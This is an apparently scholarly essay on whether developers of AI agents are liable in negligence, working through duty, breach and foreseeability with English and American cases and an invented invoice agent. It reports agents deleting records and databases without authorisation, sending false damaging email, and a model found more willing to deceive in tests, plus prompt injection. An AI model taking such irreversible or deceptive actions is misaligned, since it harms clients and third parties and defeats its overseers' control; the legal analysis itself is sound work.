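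The main exception is for what California courts call a special relationship, where the defendant mishandles a transaction that was meant to benefit the claimant. The California Supreme Court gives two examples from its earlier decisions. A notary who prepared a will carelessly had to compensate the woman who should have inherited under it. A contractor hired by a landlord could be liable to the restaurant renting the premises for finishing renovations late. By contrast, investors who had relied on a careless audit could not sue the auditor in ordinary negligence, even though their losses were "certainly" foreseeable.

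In *Adams v. Southern Pac. Transportation Co* (1975), the California Court of Appeal held that workers could not recover wages they lost after an explosion, allegedly caused by a railway's negligence, destroyed their factory. The state's supreme court later rejected any suggestion that such claims must always fail. New Jersey goes further and lets people recover if they belong to an identifiable class that the defendant had particular reason to expect would suffer financially, but hardly any other court has followed it.

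The reasons for the rule fit some agent cases poorly. The insolvency email names one business, and the deletion affects one client's records, so a court could identify who was harmed without setting a boundary such as a five-mile radius. The California Supreme Court expressly left open whether the same difficulties arise in cyberspace. But a flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of firms at once, along with their clients and those clients' customers. A court worried about unlimited claims could reasonably see a resemblance to the gas leak. If courts make an exception, the strongest candidates are people whose files the agent acted on or whom it named, because their number is naturally limited.

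In *Dittman v. UPMC*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court allowed employees to sue their employer for financial losses after a data breach. It held that an employer must take reasonable care of sensitive employee information that it stores on internet-accessible computers, and that employees can recover purely financial losses if the duty exists independently of any contract. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Supreme Court of Pennsylvania Ruling on Common Law Duty* (2018) explains that the court was applying an existing duty to new facts, because the employer had allegedly created the risk. The client could use similar reasoning against the firm that stored its records, but would have more difficulty against a developer that never held them. *Dittman* also concerned stolen data, not deleted data.

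### Whether deleted data is damaged property

The client could avoid the economic loss rule by showing that the deletion damaged its property. This would be straightforward if a clerk had burned the client's paper files, but it is harder with a digital file because deletion leaves the drive in working order, and the data often remains there until the computer reuses the space.

Courts in neighbouring areas of law have differed on whether to treat electronic data like physical property. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co.* (2007), New York's highest court treated electronic records like paper ones in a claim for conversion, the wrongful taking or withholding of property. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance* (2003), a California appeal court held that losing a database was not a "direct physical loss" under an insurance policy. England's Court of Appeal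 held in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014) that a person cannot physically possess a database. None of these cases concerned a negligence claim for deleting a file, so they offer only partial guidance.

There is a good argument for treating deletion as damage, because it changes the physical state of the storage device and can deprive the client of its records as completely as a fire would. The cost of restoring a known set of files is also limited, which removes much of the concern about endless claims. Ownership is a harder problem, because the records may be about the client but belong to the firm, and the drive may belong to a hosting company. English law generally requires a claimant to have owned the damaged property, or had a right to possess it, when the damage happened. The car rental firms in the PocketOS incident would face this difficulty, since their bookings were in PocketOS's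 database on Railway's systems.

### The client and the partner

If the client owned the records and a court treats them as tangible property, the client has a reasonable chance of establishing a duty. In Iowa, the developer would need a policy reason for an exception. In a state that examines foreseeability at this stage, the client could point to the build-cache test and similar incidents, which make it hard to call the deletion of another party's files unimaginable. If the court sees only a financial loss, the client probably needs a special relationship with the developer. A developer that sells a general office agent does not do so for this particular client's benefit. The client would have a stronger claim if the developer had designed the product specifically to look after clients' records, which is closer to the contractor renovating the restaurant.

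The partner probably has a weak claim in ordinary negligence, because its lost orders are financial losses and nobody bought the agent for the partner's benefit. But the California Supreme Court's definition of pure economic loss excludes losses that follow from a legally recognised injury to reputation. The partner may therefore have a better claim in defamation, which covers false statements to others that harm someone's reputation and does not depend on a duty of care.

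Defamation has its own requirements and defences. American claimants who are not public figures generally have to prove that the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true, and an English business has to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. The partner would also have to prove that the developer, and not just the firm whose mailbox the agent used, was responsible for publishing the email. Customers who cancelled orders because they believed the email can't sue for defamation, because it didn't damage their reputations. If cancelling cost them money, the economic loss rule will probably prevent them from recovering any of it from the developer in negligence.

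## Reasonable care against actions nobody listed

If the client persuades a judge that the developer owed it a duty of care, the client must then prove breach, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ketan Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

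That situation includes only what a reasonable developer would have known at the time. *Foreseeability Standard to Establish Negligence* quotes the English judge Viscount Simonds: "After the event even a fool is wise." A court should not judge an agent released in March 2026 by what PocketOS's founder published that April. But a developer still selling the same agent in May could have read his account and changed the product.

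### When a small risk matters

Reasonable people ignore some of the risks they can foresee. In August 1947 a batsman at a cricket ground in Cheetham Hill hit a ball over the fence and injured Bessie Stone, who was standing outside her house almost 100 yards away. The top of the fence was about 17 feet above the pitch. Lord Porter thought the evidence showed that six balls had reached the road in 38 years. The House of Lords held in *Bolton v Stone* (1951) that the club had not been negligent. Lord Reid accepted that such an accident was foreseeable, but thought the chance was so small that a reasonable person could ignore it. He thought the case was close to the borderline, and would have decided against the club if the risk had been anything more than extremely small.

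Lord Reid explained the limits of that decision in the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, a 1966 Australian appeal. Engineers on the ship Wagon Mound had carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where workers were using welding equipment to repair two other ships. Two days later the oil caught fire, probably because hot metal fell on something flammable floating in it.

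Furnace oil is very hard to light on open water. The trial judge found that reasonable ship's officers would have thought a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances, and rejected the shipowners' negligence claim. The Privy Council disagreed, holding that a competent chief engineer would have realised the risk was real and had no reason to ignore it, since the spill was a criminal offence and wasted expensive oil. A reasonable person does not neglect even a remote risk when it is so easy to remove.

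Together, the two cases mean that a low probability excuses a developer only if there was also a good reason not to deal with the risk. If an agent can check in a fraction of a second, without bothering anybody, whether an invoice has already been paid, the rarity of duplicate payments does not justify leaving out the check.

The wharf's owners had sued over the same fire a few years earlier and lost, because on the evidence in their case nobody could have been expected to know that the oil would burn. They had a reason not to argue otherwise. Their own manager had let the welding resume beside the oil, so proof that the ship's engineer should have foreseen a fire would have suggested that the manager should have too. At the time, a claimant's own carelessness was a complete defence in New South Wales. A firm suing over its own agent has a milder version of this problem. The more evidence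 it produces that everyone knew agents delete files, the more careless its own decision to give the agent the shared drive looks. The client didn't make that decision, so it can use all the evidence.

Courts may also treat a rare accident differently once it starts to recur. In *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020), the High Court judge contrasted *Bolton* with *Miller v Jackson* (1977), in which cricket balls repeatedly landed on houses beside a ground. One of the appeal judges in *Miller* considered the club negligent every time a ball came over the fence and did damage. An agent that handles millions of tasks may soon repeat a rare error, which would put its developer in the club's position.

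### The Hand formula

American lawyers often express this weighing as a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge. In January 1944 the Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted her moorings. A tanker's propeller made a hole in her hull, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the damage. The Second Circuit had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss.

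Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the injury (B < PL). If a precaution would prevent only some of the harm, its burden is weighed against that part alone. Hand thought no general rule could settle when a barge needs an attendant, since the danger varies with the weather and how crowded the harbour is, and an attendant has to go ashore sometimes. He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

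The same comparison works for an agent. In an invented example, an agent carries out a million tasks, one in every 100,000 includes a harmful unplanned action, and each such action costs somebody $40,000. The developer should therefore expect 10 harmful actions and $400,000 of losses. A confirmation step would cost two cents a task, mostly in users' time, or $20,000 in total, and would prevent half of the losses, saving $200,000. Under Hand's formula, a developer that leaves it out is careless.

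The developer can do this calculation without knowing which action will go wrong. The ten could be nine deletions and a false email, or ten duplicate payments. The developer needs only a rough idea of how often something goes wrong, how much harm it does on average, and how much of that harm a confirmation would prevent. Estimating the last figure requires knowing something about the kinds of failure, since a confirmation before payments does nothing about emails, but the recorded failures fall into a few kinds.

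The developer should add the step if it costs less per task than p × L × e, where p is the rate of harmful actions, L is the average loss and e is the share of losses that the step prevents. Here that is 1/100,000 × $40,000 × 0.5, or 20 cents. Each row below the first changes one number and keeps the others the same.

| Change | Cost per task | Expected saving per task | Must the developer add the step? |
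|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 cents | 20 cents | Yes |
| One harmful action per two million tasks | 2 cents | 1 cent | No |
| Average loss of $3,000 | 2 cents | 1.5 cents | No |
| The step prevents only 4% of losses | 2 cents | 1.6 cents | No |
| The step costs 25 cents | 25 cents | 20 cents | No |

Changing any one of these numbers tenfold would not change the answer, so a court could reach it from rough estimates.

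The number of tasks makes no difference here because the precaution's cost rises with it, but it matters when the cost is fixed. If extra testing costs $150,000 and prevents half of the losses, it is worth doing for a million tasks, where it saves $200,000, but not for 500,000, where it saves $100,000. A large developer may therefore have to test more than a small one selling an identical agent.

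At a wage of $36 an hour, two cents also pays for only two seconds of a person's attention. A confirmation that takes 30 seconds costs 30 cents, which is more than it saves. But if the agent asks only before actions that it can't undo, and these arise in one task out of 50, the average cost falls to 0.6 cents per task. The developer should add this step if it still catches half of the losses.

Expensive precautions can pass the test when the possible harm is large enough. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A $200 million safety programme that lowers the probability from 0.5% to 0.1% would reduce expected harm by $800 million.

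Probability is the hardest of these numbers to find. A developer would have to run about 300,000 realistic tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks. The developer is more likely to learn the rate from its customers after release, so reasonable care also includes monitoring and updates.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic. California's jury instruction contains no formula, and English judges don't use one either. They consider how likely an accident is, how serious it could be and what precautions are available, as the High Court explained in *Lewis*. Lord Reid's view that a reasonable person disregards only extremely small risks could be stricter on a developer than a comparison of costs.

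### Precautions and what they cost

Most of the obvious precautions make the agent slower, more expensive or less capable.

| Precaution | Effect in the invoice example | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Might reveal that the agent deletes files when space runs short | A later release, and perhaps a more hesitant agent |
| Narrow default permissions | The agent can read the shared drive but not delete from it | Somebody has to free the space or grant more access |
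| Confirmation of irreversible acts | An employee reads the insolvency email before it goes out | Interruptions, and work that waits overnight for an answer |
| Spending limit | A monthly limit of $50,000 blocks the second $40,000 payment | The same limit then blocks a genuine invoice for $15,000 |
| Backups | The firm can restore the client's records | Storage, and copies of data that somebody may have wanted gone |
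| Logs | The firm can find out what happened and warn the right people | Storage, and another record of confidential mail |
| Warnings | The firm might decide to keep the agent off the shared drive | Little, though people stop reading frequent warnings |

Backups are probably the hardest precaution to argue against, because they work whatever the reason for a deletion and barely interfere with the agent. The same is true of the undo period that Railway introduced after the PocketOS incident. Email has no good equivalent, because nobody can take back a message that a customer has already read. A developer could delay outgoing messages for a few minutes, but that helps only if somebody checks them before they go out.

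Asking users to confirm actions has a similar weakness. Anthropic's figures on how often experienced users let Claude Code approve its own actions suggest that many people stop checking. If most users click "yes" without reading, confirmation might prevent far less than half of the losses, and a developer may do better to ask only about the actions that matter most.

Narrow permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic, in its guidance on agents, explains that overly permissive tool access can expose even a well-trained model to exploitation. Anthropic also acknowledges in the guidance that no defence is guaranteed to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email. A developer that can't fix a weakness inside the model has more reason to limit what the agent can reach.

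*Lewis* shows that a warning may add little when the danger is obvious. Phoebe Lewis was walking along a path in London's Battersea Park when a cricket ball hit her in the eye. The trial judge awarded her nearly £17,000, mainly because the council had put up no warning signs. The High Court reversed this, since anyone on the path could see adults playing cricket and would expect them to be using a hard ball. Likewise, a notice that AI can make mistakes adds little to what people already know. A warning that the agent may delete files when it runs out of space would be more useful because the firm could act on it, but the client and the partner would see neither warning.

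Section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006 also allows English courts to consider whether requiring a precaution would prevent or limit a "desirable activity". A developer could use this against a claim that its agent should have asked before every step, since the firm using the agent would then have to do much of the work itself. The argument would be much weaker against a claim that the agent should have kept a copy of the files it deleted.

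### What the developer ought to have known

Ramakrishnan looked for AI developers that had defended their models' dangerous behaviour as impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Developers had instead argued that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when it was sued over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after its chatbot allegedly encouraged him.

Surprise would be a difficult defence anyway, because courts also consider what a defendant ought to have known (constructive knowledge). The Privy Council judged the Wagon Mound's chief engineer by that standard, and he probably ought to have known that this kind of oil had caught fire on water before. Some of the best evidence of what AI developers ought to have known is in documents they wrote themselves.

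Anthropic's filing for its stock market debut is an example. Companies selling shares to the public in the United States have to disclose their risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages covered risks, including the possibility that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* describes a more specific warning that an agent with access to a customer's systems could delete data or carry out financial transactions, which might be difficult to reverse.

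Those are two of the three things that go wrong in the invoice example. Anthropic could hardly argue now that a reasonable developer would never have thought of them. Its competitors would struggle to argue this too, because the filing is public and the test is what a reasonable developer would know.

The warning proves less about how likely the harm was. A company has good reason to mention even remote risks, because investors might sue it for leaving them out, and a list of possible events doesn't give the probabilities that Hand's formula needs. Vaguer warnings prove almost nothing. Ervine (2026) quotes another company's warning that it might not find all "AI-related issues, deficiencies, and/or failures before they arise", which doesn't identify any particular kind of failure.

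Developers' safety reports tend to be more precise. Many developers publish a system card with each new model, describing the tests they ran and the problems they found. They also publish separate risk assessments. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic's February 2026 assessment rated the risk of harm from actions taken largely by the models themselves as low but not negligible. When told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly in some tests, Claude Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants.

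Two months later, an agent running on Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's database. The earlier finding was about deception, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic should have expected a deletion. A claimant needs a document about the kind of failure that caused the harm.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that, because of published incidents, a business using agents already knows or ought to know that they can take unauthorised, irreversible actions. It also argues that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so nobody can rely on it to deny that the risk existed. The paper is about deployers, but its argument seems stronger against a developer, which receives complaints from all its customers. The argument is convincing about knowledge but doesn't establish breach, because a claimant must still identify something reasonable that the developer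 failed to do.

That can be difficult for an outsider who doesn't know what tests the developer ran. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction itself when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer or clearly defeats legitimate expectations of safety. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. He reasons that such behaviour usually means the developer either missed a serious risk that some precaution would have detected, or knew about it and released the model anyway. This is persuasive for a chatbot that encourages suicide, but less so for a duplicate payment that happens once in 100,000 tasks, which very good testing could easily miss.

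### Does this punish openness?

Ramakrishnan takes seriously the worry that a company may write fewer safety reports if they can be used against it in court. Testing can produce evidence that a model causes harm and that the company knew about the danger, and proof that it knew can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Companies already have commercial reasons not to look for bad news about their products. American makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods face regulators that can demand tests or reports, but Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI. California and New York now require leading developers to disclose some of their safety protocols, but those laws are aimed at catastrophes.

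A company that avoids testing also takes a risk. Records of careful testing are good evidence of reasonable care, and OpenAI relied on its tests in the Raine case. If a reasonable developer would have run a test, a court can also treat the defendant as knowing what it would have revealed. But the claimant then has to prove what the test would have found, which is much harder than quoting published results, so avoiding tests can still help a company in court.

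Ramakrishnan doubts that making developers liable without fault would remove the problem, even though their knowledge would no longer decide the case. Evidence of bad conduct would still increase damages, and companies would have even more reason to avoid producing evidence that their model caused the harm. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model or to keep it on its own servers, where it can log what users do. If somebody uses a downloaded model for a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model it was. Under either rule, this gives the developer a reason to prefer allowing downloads, the riskier option, but under negligence a jury might treat that choice as careless.

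He concludes that liability alone is not enough, and that government bodies or independent experts should check whether developers are investigating risks properly. American evidence law already addresses the same concern in a small way. Courts generally don't let a claimant use a safety improvement made after the accident to prove negligence, because they don't want to discourage improvements. No similar general rule protects test results from before the accident.

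The worry is weakest for documents that a developer has no choice about, because securities law will still require risk statements and people like PocketOS's founder will still describe what happened to them. It is strongest for voluntary internal tests, which are also the most likely to reveal how often an agent fails.

### The harm that remains

In the invented example, the confirmation step leaves five harmful actions and $200,000 of losses. A second precaution that halved those losses would be worth up to 10 cents a task, and a third that halved them again would be worth up to five cents. Eventually the next precaution would cost more than it saves, and a reasonable developer stops adding them. Under negligence law, whoever suffers the remaining losses bears them.

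The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, considers this a fundamental limitation. He argues that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so a court cannot name a reasonable precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid similarly said in *Bolton* that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would be inviting punitive damages if it told a jury that it had been unable to reduce the risk of egregiously dangerous behaviour.

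This is a good answer for an agent that does more harm than good, but it doesn't help people harmed by one that is useful on balance. Suppose the agent saves a dollar's worth of work on every task, after all its costs. A million tasks then bring $1 million of benefits against $200,000 of remaining losses. Releasing the agent was therefore reasonable, and the developer took every precaution worth its cost. Five people still lose $40,000 each. If the client is one of them, it has no negligence claim against the developer, even though the developer could have predicted before the first task that about five people would lose that much.

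## How exactly the harm must have been foreseeable

Even if the client proves that the developer was careless, for example because it left out a confirmation step that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, the developer can argue that it is not liable for this particular harm. It can say that nobody could have expected an agent assigned to pay invoices to delete a client's records. Whether that argument works depends on how specifically the court describes the harm, and the law gives little guidance on how specific the description should be.

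### Damage of a foreseeable kind

Until 1961, a careless defendant in England could owe compensation for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. In *Re Polemis* (1921), stevedores let a board fall into a ship's hold. The board caused a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Some damage from the falling board was foreseeable, but the fire was not. The company responsible for the stevedores still had to pay for the whole loss, because the fire was a direct result of their carelessness.

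The Privy Council rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*. The wharf owners had sued unsuccessfully over the Sydney Harbour fire, which nobody could have foreseen on the evidence in their case. The oil had also caused some easily foreseeable damage by congealing on the wharf's slipways and interfering with work. The owners claimed nothing for this, but it raised the question whether a defendant who causes some foreseeable damage must also pay for damage that was unforeseeable.

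Viscount Simonds answered that each claim "rests on its own bottom". A defendant is liable only for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". He thought it would be hard to defend a system that compensated one person for unforeseeable damage, but not another who suffered the same damage, just because the first had also suffered some foreseeable damage.

Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords considered what counts as the same kind of harm. Post Office workmen had gone for tea, leaving an open manhole under a tent with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp and went exploring. The younger boy knocked it into the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and he fell in and was severely burned. Experts thought the explosion too unlikely for anyone to have foreseen, and the Scottish courts rejected his claim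 for that reason.

The five judges in the House of Lords unanimously disagreed, because a boy playing with a paraffin lamp might well burn himself, and this boy had suffered burns. Lord Guest treated the explosion as just one way a lamp can burn somebody. Lord Reid called the lamp "a known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably, and added that a defendant must pay even if the damage is much greater than anyone could have foreseen. Lord Pearce thought it unfair to demand too much precision from claimants, because "the facets of misadventure are innumerable".

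The settled rule is therefore that the type of harm must be foreseeable, but its extent and the exact way it happens need not be. (The firm's claim under its contract has a separate test.) This matters for agents because their possible actions differ mostly in how they cause harm, rather than in the type of harm they cause. Many of the ten billion sequences of actions open to the invoice agent could end with the client's records gone, and a court following *Hughes* has no reason to ask whether anyone could have foreseen the particular one that did. If the records are worth $5 million when the developer would have guessed $40,000, the developer owes $5 million.

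A defendant can still win, as the Court of Appeal's decision in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963) showed later the same year. Somebody at a factory accidentally knocked a loose cover into a bath of molten sodium cyanide at 800°C. Nobody thought this dangerous, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who had come to deliver a message. Experiments after the accident showed that the asbestos and cement cover broke down above 500°C and produced steam. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than 20 years.

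Doughty's lawyer pointed out that a falling cover might foreseeably have splashed somebody, and that a splash would also have caused burns. Lord Pearce, who had sat in *Hughes* nine months earlier, rejected this argument, even though it seems sufficient under *Hughes*. He considered it "quite unrealistic" to treat the eruption as a variant of splashing. Lord Justice Diplock noted that, given what people knew at the time, the factory would not have been careless even if it had put the cover into the bath on purpose.

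Both claimants suffered burns, so the two decisions are hard to reconcile if the type of harm means only the type of injury. According to a case summary, *Doughty v Turner Ltd*, the Privy Council doubted the later decision in 2004. The best explanation is probably that it was common knowledge that paraffin could burn people, but nobody knew that the cover could explode.

An agent that can delete files now looks more like the paraffin lamp in Hughes v Lord Advocate, because incident reports have made the danger well known, even if nobody can predict what will set it off. An agent could still have some property that nobody suspects until it does harm, as the asbestos cement cover did in Doughty v Turner, but that defence is lost once the property is known. A factory that kept using the same covers after learning that experiments had revealed the danger could not have relied on it.

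### The risk that made the conduct careless

Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third)* instead limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands his loaded shotgun to a nine-year-old girl, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. He was careless because she might have shot somebody. The gun was not especially heavy, so he is not liable for the broken toe, even though it would not have happened if he had kept the gun.

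Real cases are often less clear. In *Hill v. Damm* (Iowa Court of Appeals, 2011), a school bus driver let a thirteen-year-old girl off at the wrong stop, near the business of a neighbour who had sexually abused her. Her mother had arranged for her to use a stop visible from their home. The neighbour met the girl and had her killed. The trial judge ended the parents' case against the bus company, reasoning that the company had to guard only against further sexual abuse. The parents described the risk more broadly, as physical harm to their daughter.

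The Court of Appeals of Iowa held that a jury should have decided between these descriptions. It quoted the Restatement's commentary, which says that "no rule can be provided about the appropriate level of generality". Under the commentary, when two plausible descriptions lead to different results, the jury uses common sense to choose between them, though the line is "somewhat arbitrary". The commentary also says that earlier incidents can make an otherwise unforeseeable risk foreseeable.

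A developer sued in Iowa would therefore struggle to end the case before trial by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. The judge is not allowed to consider that argument at the duty stage and will usually leave it to a jury at this later stage. But section 29, like section 7, appears in a volume on physical harm. Of the three acts in the invoice example, it most naturally applies to the deletion, and then only if the court treats the records as tangible property.

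### Three descriptions of each act

Lawyers for the two sides can describe the same act at very different levels of detail. The table gives the likely answer to whether the harm was foreseeable at each level.

| What the agent did | Narrow description | Middle description | Broad description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid $40,000 twice | It pays this supplier's $40,000 invoice a second time: probably yes | An agent that pays bills pays the wrong amount: yes | Somebody loses money: yes |
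| Deleted the client's records | While paying invoices, it deletes one client's records to free space: arguable | An agent with access to files deletes some that people need: yes | Somebody suffers a loss: yes |
| Announced the partner's insolvency | While paying invoices, it tells a partner's customers that the partner is insolvent: probably no | An agent that writes email sends outsiders a false statement about a business: yes | Somebody suffers a loss: yes |

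How the harm is described matters least for the payment, because people were already paying bills twice long before agents existed. For the deletion, the agent's release date matters too. In Gray Swan's test, an agent freed space by deleting another team's file. That is close to the narrow description, so a developer that released its agent after the test would have trouble arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, even under that description. The description matters most for the email. None of the recorded incidents matches the narrow description, but the false murder tip and Ash's invented allegation are close to the middle one.

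The English cases rule out much of the narrow column. The agent was paying invoices at the time and the drive was short of space, but these facts concern how the deletion came about. After *Hughes*, a claimant doesn't have to show that anyone could have foreseen them. Without them, the narrow description becomes the loss of a client's records, which is close to the middle description.

*The Wagon Mound (No 1)* causes a similar problem for the broad column. The oil on the slipways and the fire damaged the same wharf, yet the Privy Council treated them as different kinds of damage. If "damage to the wharf" was too broad a description, "somebody suffers a loss" must be too. The right level is therefore narrower than property damage in general and broader than burns from exploding paraffin vapour. That range leaves room for argument, but all three middle descriptions seem to fall within it. *Doughty*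 gives the developer some support for a narrower description, provided that nobody suspected the danger.

### How likely was it?

It might seem that a court could settle the matter by asking how probable the harm was. But the probability depends on the description. In the earlier invented example, an agent carries out a million tasks and one in every 100,000 includes a harmful act. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act is

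1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

Now suppose that there are 10,000 kinds of harmful act, all equally likely. The developer should expect ten harmful acts in total, but the chance of seeing any given kind is only about one in a thousand. Using the same figures, the client's lawyer can truthfully say that harm was practically certain, and the developer's lawyer can truthfully say that the odds against this particular harm were about a thousand to one.

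The next table shows what happens between those extremes if a court groups the same harmful acts into fewer kinds.

| Number of equally likely kinds | Expected acts of each kind | Chance that a given kind occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 5 | 2 | 86% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Real kinds of failure are not equally likely, and no court has set a percentage above which harm becomes foreseeable. Even so, the table shows that a probability can't be used to choose the description, because someone has to choose the description before calculating a probability.

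Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, describes two American approaches to how exactly the harm must have been foreseeable. Under the "array-of-risks" approach, the harm need only be one of the risks that together made the conduct careless. Under the "refocused-breach" approach, the risk of that harm alone must have been enough to make the conduct careless. Kowert reports that courts have been moving towards the array-of-risks approach, under which many more harms count as foreseeable.

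The confirmation step from the same example costs $20,000 and cuts expected losses from $400,000 to $200,000, so leaving it out is careless. But if those losses are spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of act, each kind accounts for only $40. The step would save $20 of that, which is far too little to justify its cost. Under the refocused-breach approach, the developer would therefore have been careless but owe nothing to anyone, whichever harmful act occurred.

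That result makes no sense, and it depends entirely on how finely the court divides the acts. If the court divides them into five kinds instead of 10,000, each kind accounts for $80,000, the step saves $40,000 of that, and the developer is liable for all five. The array-of-risks approach avoids this problem. If a court adds many small risks together to decide that the developer should have taken a precaution, it should also accept that each risk is part of why omitting the precaution was careless.

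### Can emergent behaviour defeat foreseeability?

Some writers think the foreseeability test fails altogether for autonomous systems. Curtis Karnow has doubted whether any traditional American tort doctrine can deal with truly autonomous robots. According to the summary of his reasoning in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019), a complex robot and its unpredictable surroundings interact in such complicated ways that neither the robot's actions nor the resulting harms are foreseeable in the sense that the law requires.

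They add that other writers see a similar danger in emergent behaviour, which comes from the way a system's parts interact and can't be traced to any one part. Such behaviour might cause categories of harm that nobody could have foreseen. Erdélyi and Erdélyi agree that some AI systems fail the legal test, and they propose a guarantee scheme, paid for at least partly by the AI industry, to compensate people who would be unlikely to win in court.

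The part of Karnow's argument about an agent's unpredictable actions doesn't help a developer much if the exact manner of the harm need not be foreseeable. The developer needs the kind of harm to have been unforeseeable.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that the harm current AI systems cause is usually foreseeable enough for negligence. He thinks much of the legal writing on AI exaggerates how unpredictable the technology is. People can foresee that an AI system will make errors, and roughly what those errors will do, and negligence law requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable. He makes the argument mainly about deployers but extends it to developers. Gabriel Weil also favours a broad reading of foreseeability.

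Kowert had reached a similar view in 2017, relying on the New York case *Derdiarian v. Felix*. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, knocking a worker into a container of boiling liquid. The court held that nobody needed to anticipate exactly how the accident would happen, and left its foreseeability to a jury. Kowert concludes that a developer is unlikely to escape liability by showing that it could not have known exactly how its software would react.

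Herbosch's conclusion seems right for now, but the reason he gives is getting weaker. He reasons that existing AI systems are built for specific tasks, so their harms, such as a wrong analysis or a car crash, are easy to identify. He accepts that this could change as agents become more autonomous. An agent that handles a firm's mailbox, card and shared drive is already somewhat less specialised, and a coding agent with a command line is even less so.

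The recorded incidents support his conclusion better, because they keep falling into the same few kinds even though agents now do a much wider range of work. This evidence also has a weakness, because people sorted the incidents into categories after they happened, and with hindsight almost any incident fits a category. A more convincing test would fix the categories first and then count how many later incidents fall outside them.

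Karnow's argument is most plausible for harm that many agents cause together. Suppose agents at hundreds of firms read the false insolvency email. As a precaution, each agent stops all payments and orders involving the partner, and within days the partner really is insolvent. Each agent has behaved defensibly, and no test of a single agent would have revealed the danger. But bank runs work in much the same way, so a court might not accept that nobody could have foreseen this kind of collapse.

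### The developer's best argument

A developer's stronger argument, which doesn't rely on emergent behaviour, is that knowing an agent will cause some harm shouldn't make every harm foreseeable. Every developer knows that a widely used agent will eventually harm somebody somehow. If that were enough, the test would never exclude anything, and a careless developer would have to pay for every consequence. That would bring back the rule in *Re Polemis*, which the Privy Council rejected as too harsh.

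*Doughty* supports this argument. The trial judge thought the factory should take every possible precaution against dropping anything into the bath that could cause an explosion. Lord Justice Diplock replied that this amounted to strict liability, because any explosion would prove that the object could cause one, however carefully the factory had checked. A duty to prevent "harmful actions by the agent" has the same fault, because any action that causes harm would be one the developer had a duty to prevent.

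The argument succeeds against the broad description, but it doesn't require the court to adopt the narrow one. A judge can agree that "some harm" is too vague and still hold that the loss of files is a foreseeable result of giving an agent power to delete them. "Loss of files" is specific enough to exclude other harms, such as a false email or a payment to the wrong supplier.

A developer is also less sympathetic than the factory in *Doughty*. The factory had bought an ordinary cover from a reputable manufacturer, and the whole trade believed it was safe. The developer designed the agent, chose what it could do and had the best opportunity to test it.

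### What could fix the description

Section 29 suggests identifying the precaution that the developer should have taken, then describing the harm in terms of the risks that precaution guards against.

| What the developer carelessly left out | The risk it guards against | Acts in the invoice example that fall within it |
|---|---|---|
| A check for invoices already paid | Paying the same bill twice | The second payment |
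| Copies of deleted files | Losing files that somebody needs | The deletion |
| A review of email to outsiders | Sending false or private information | The insolvency email |
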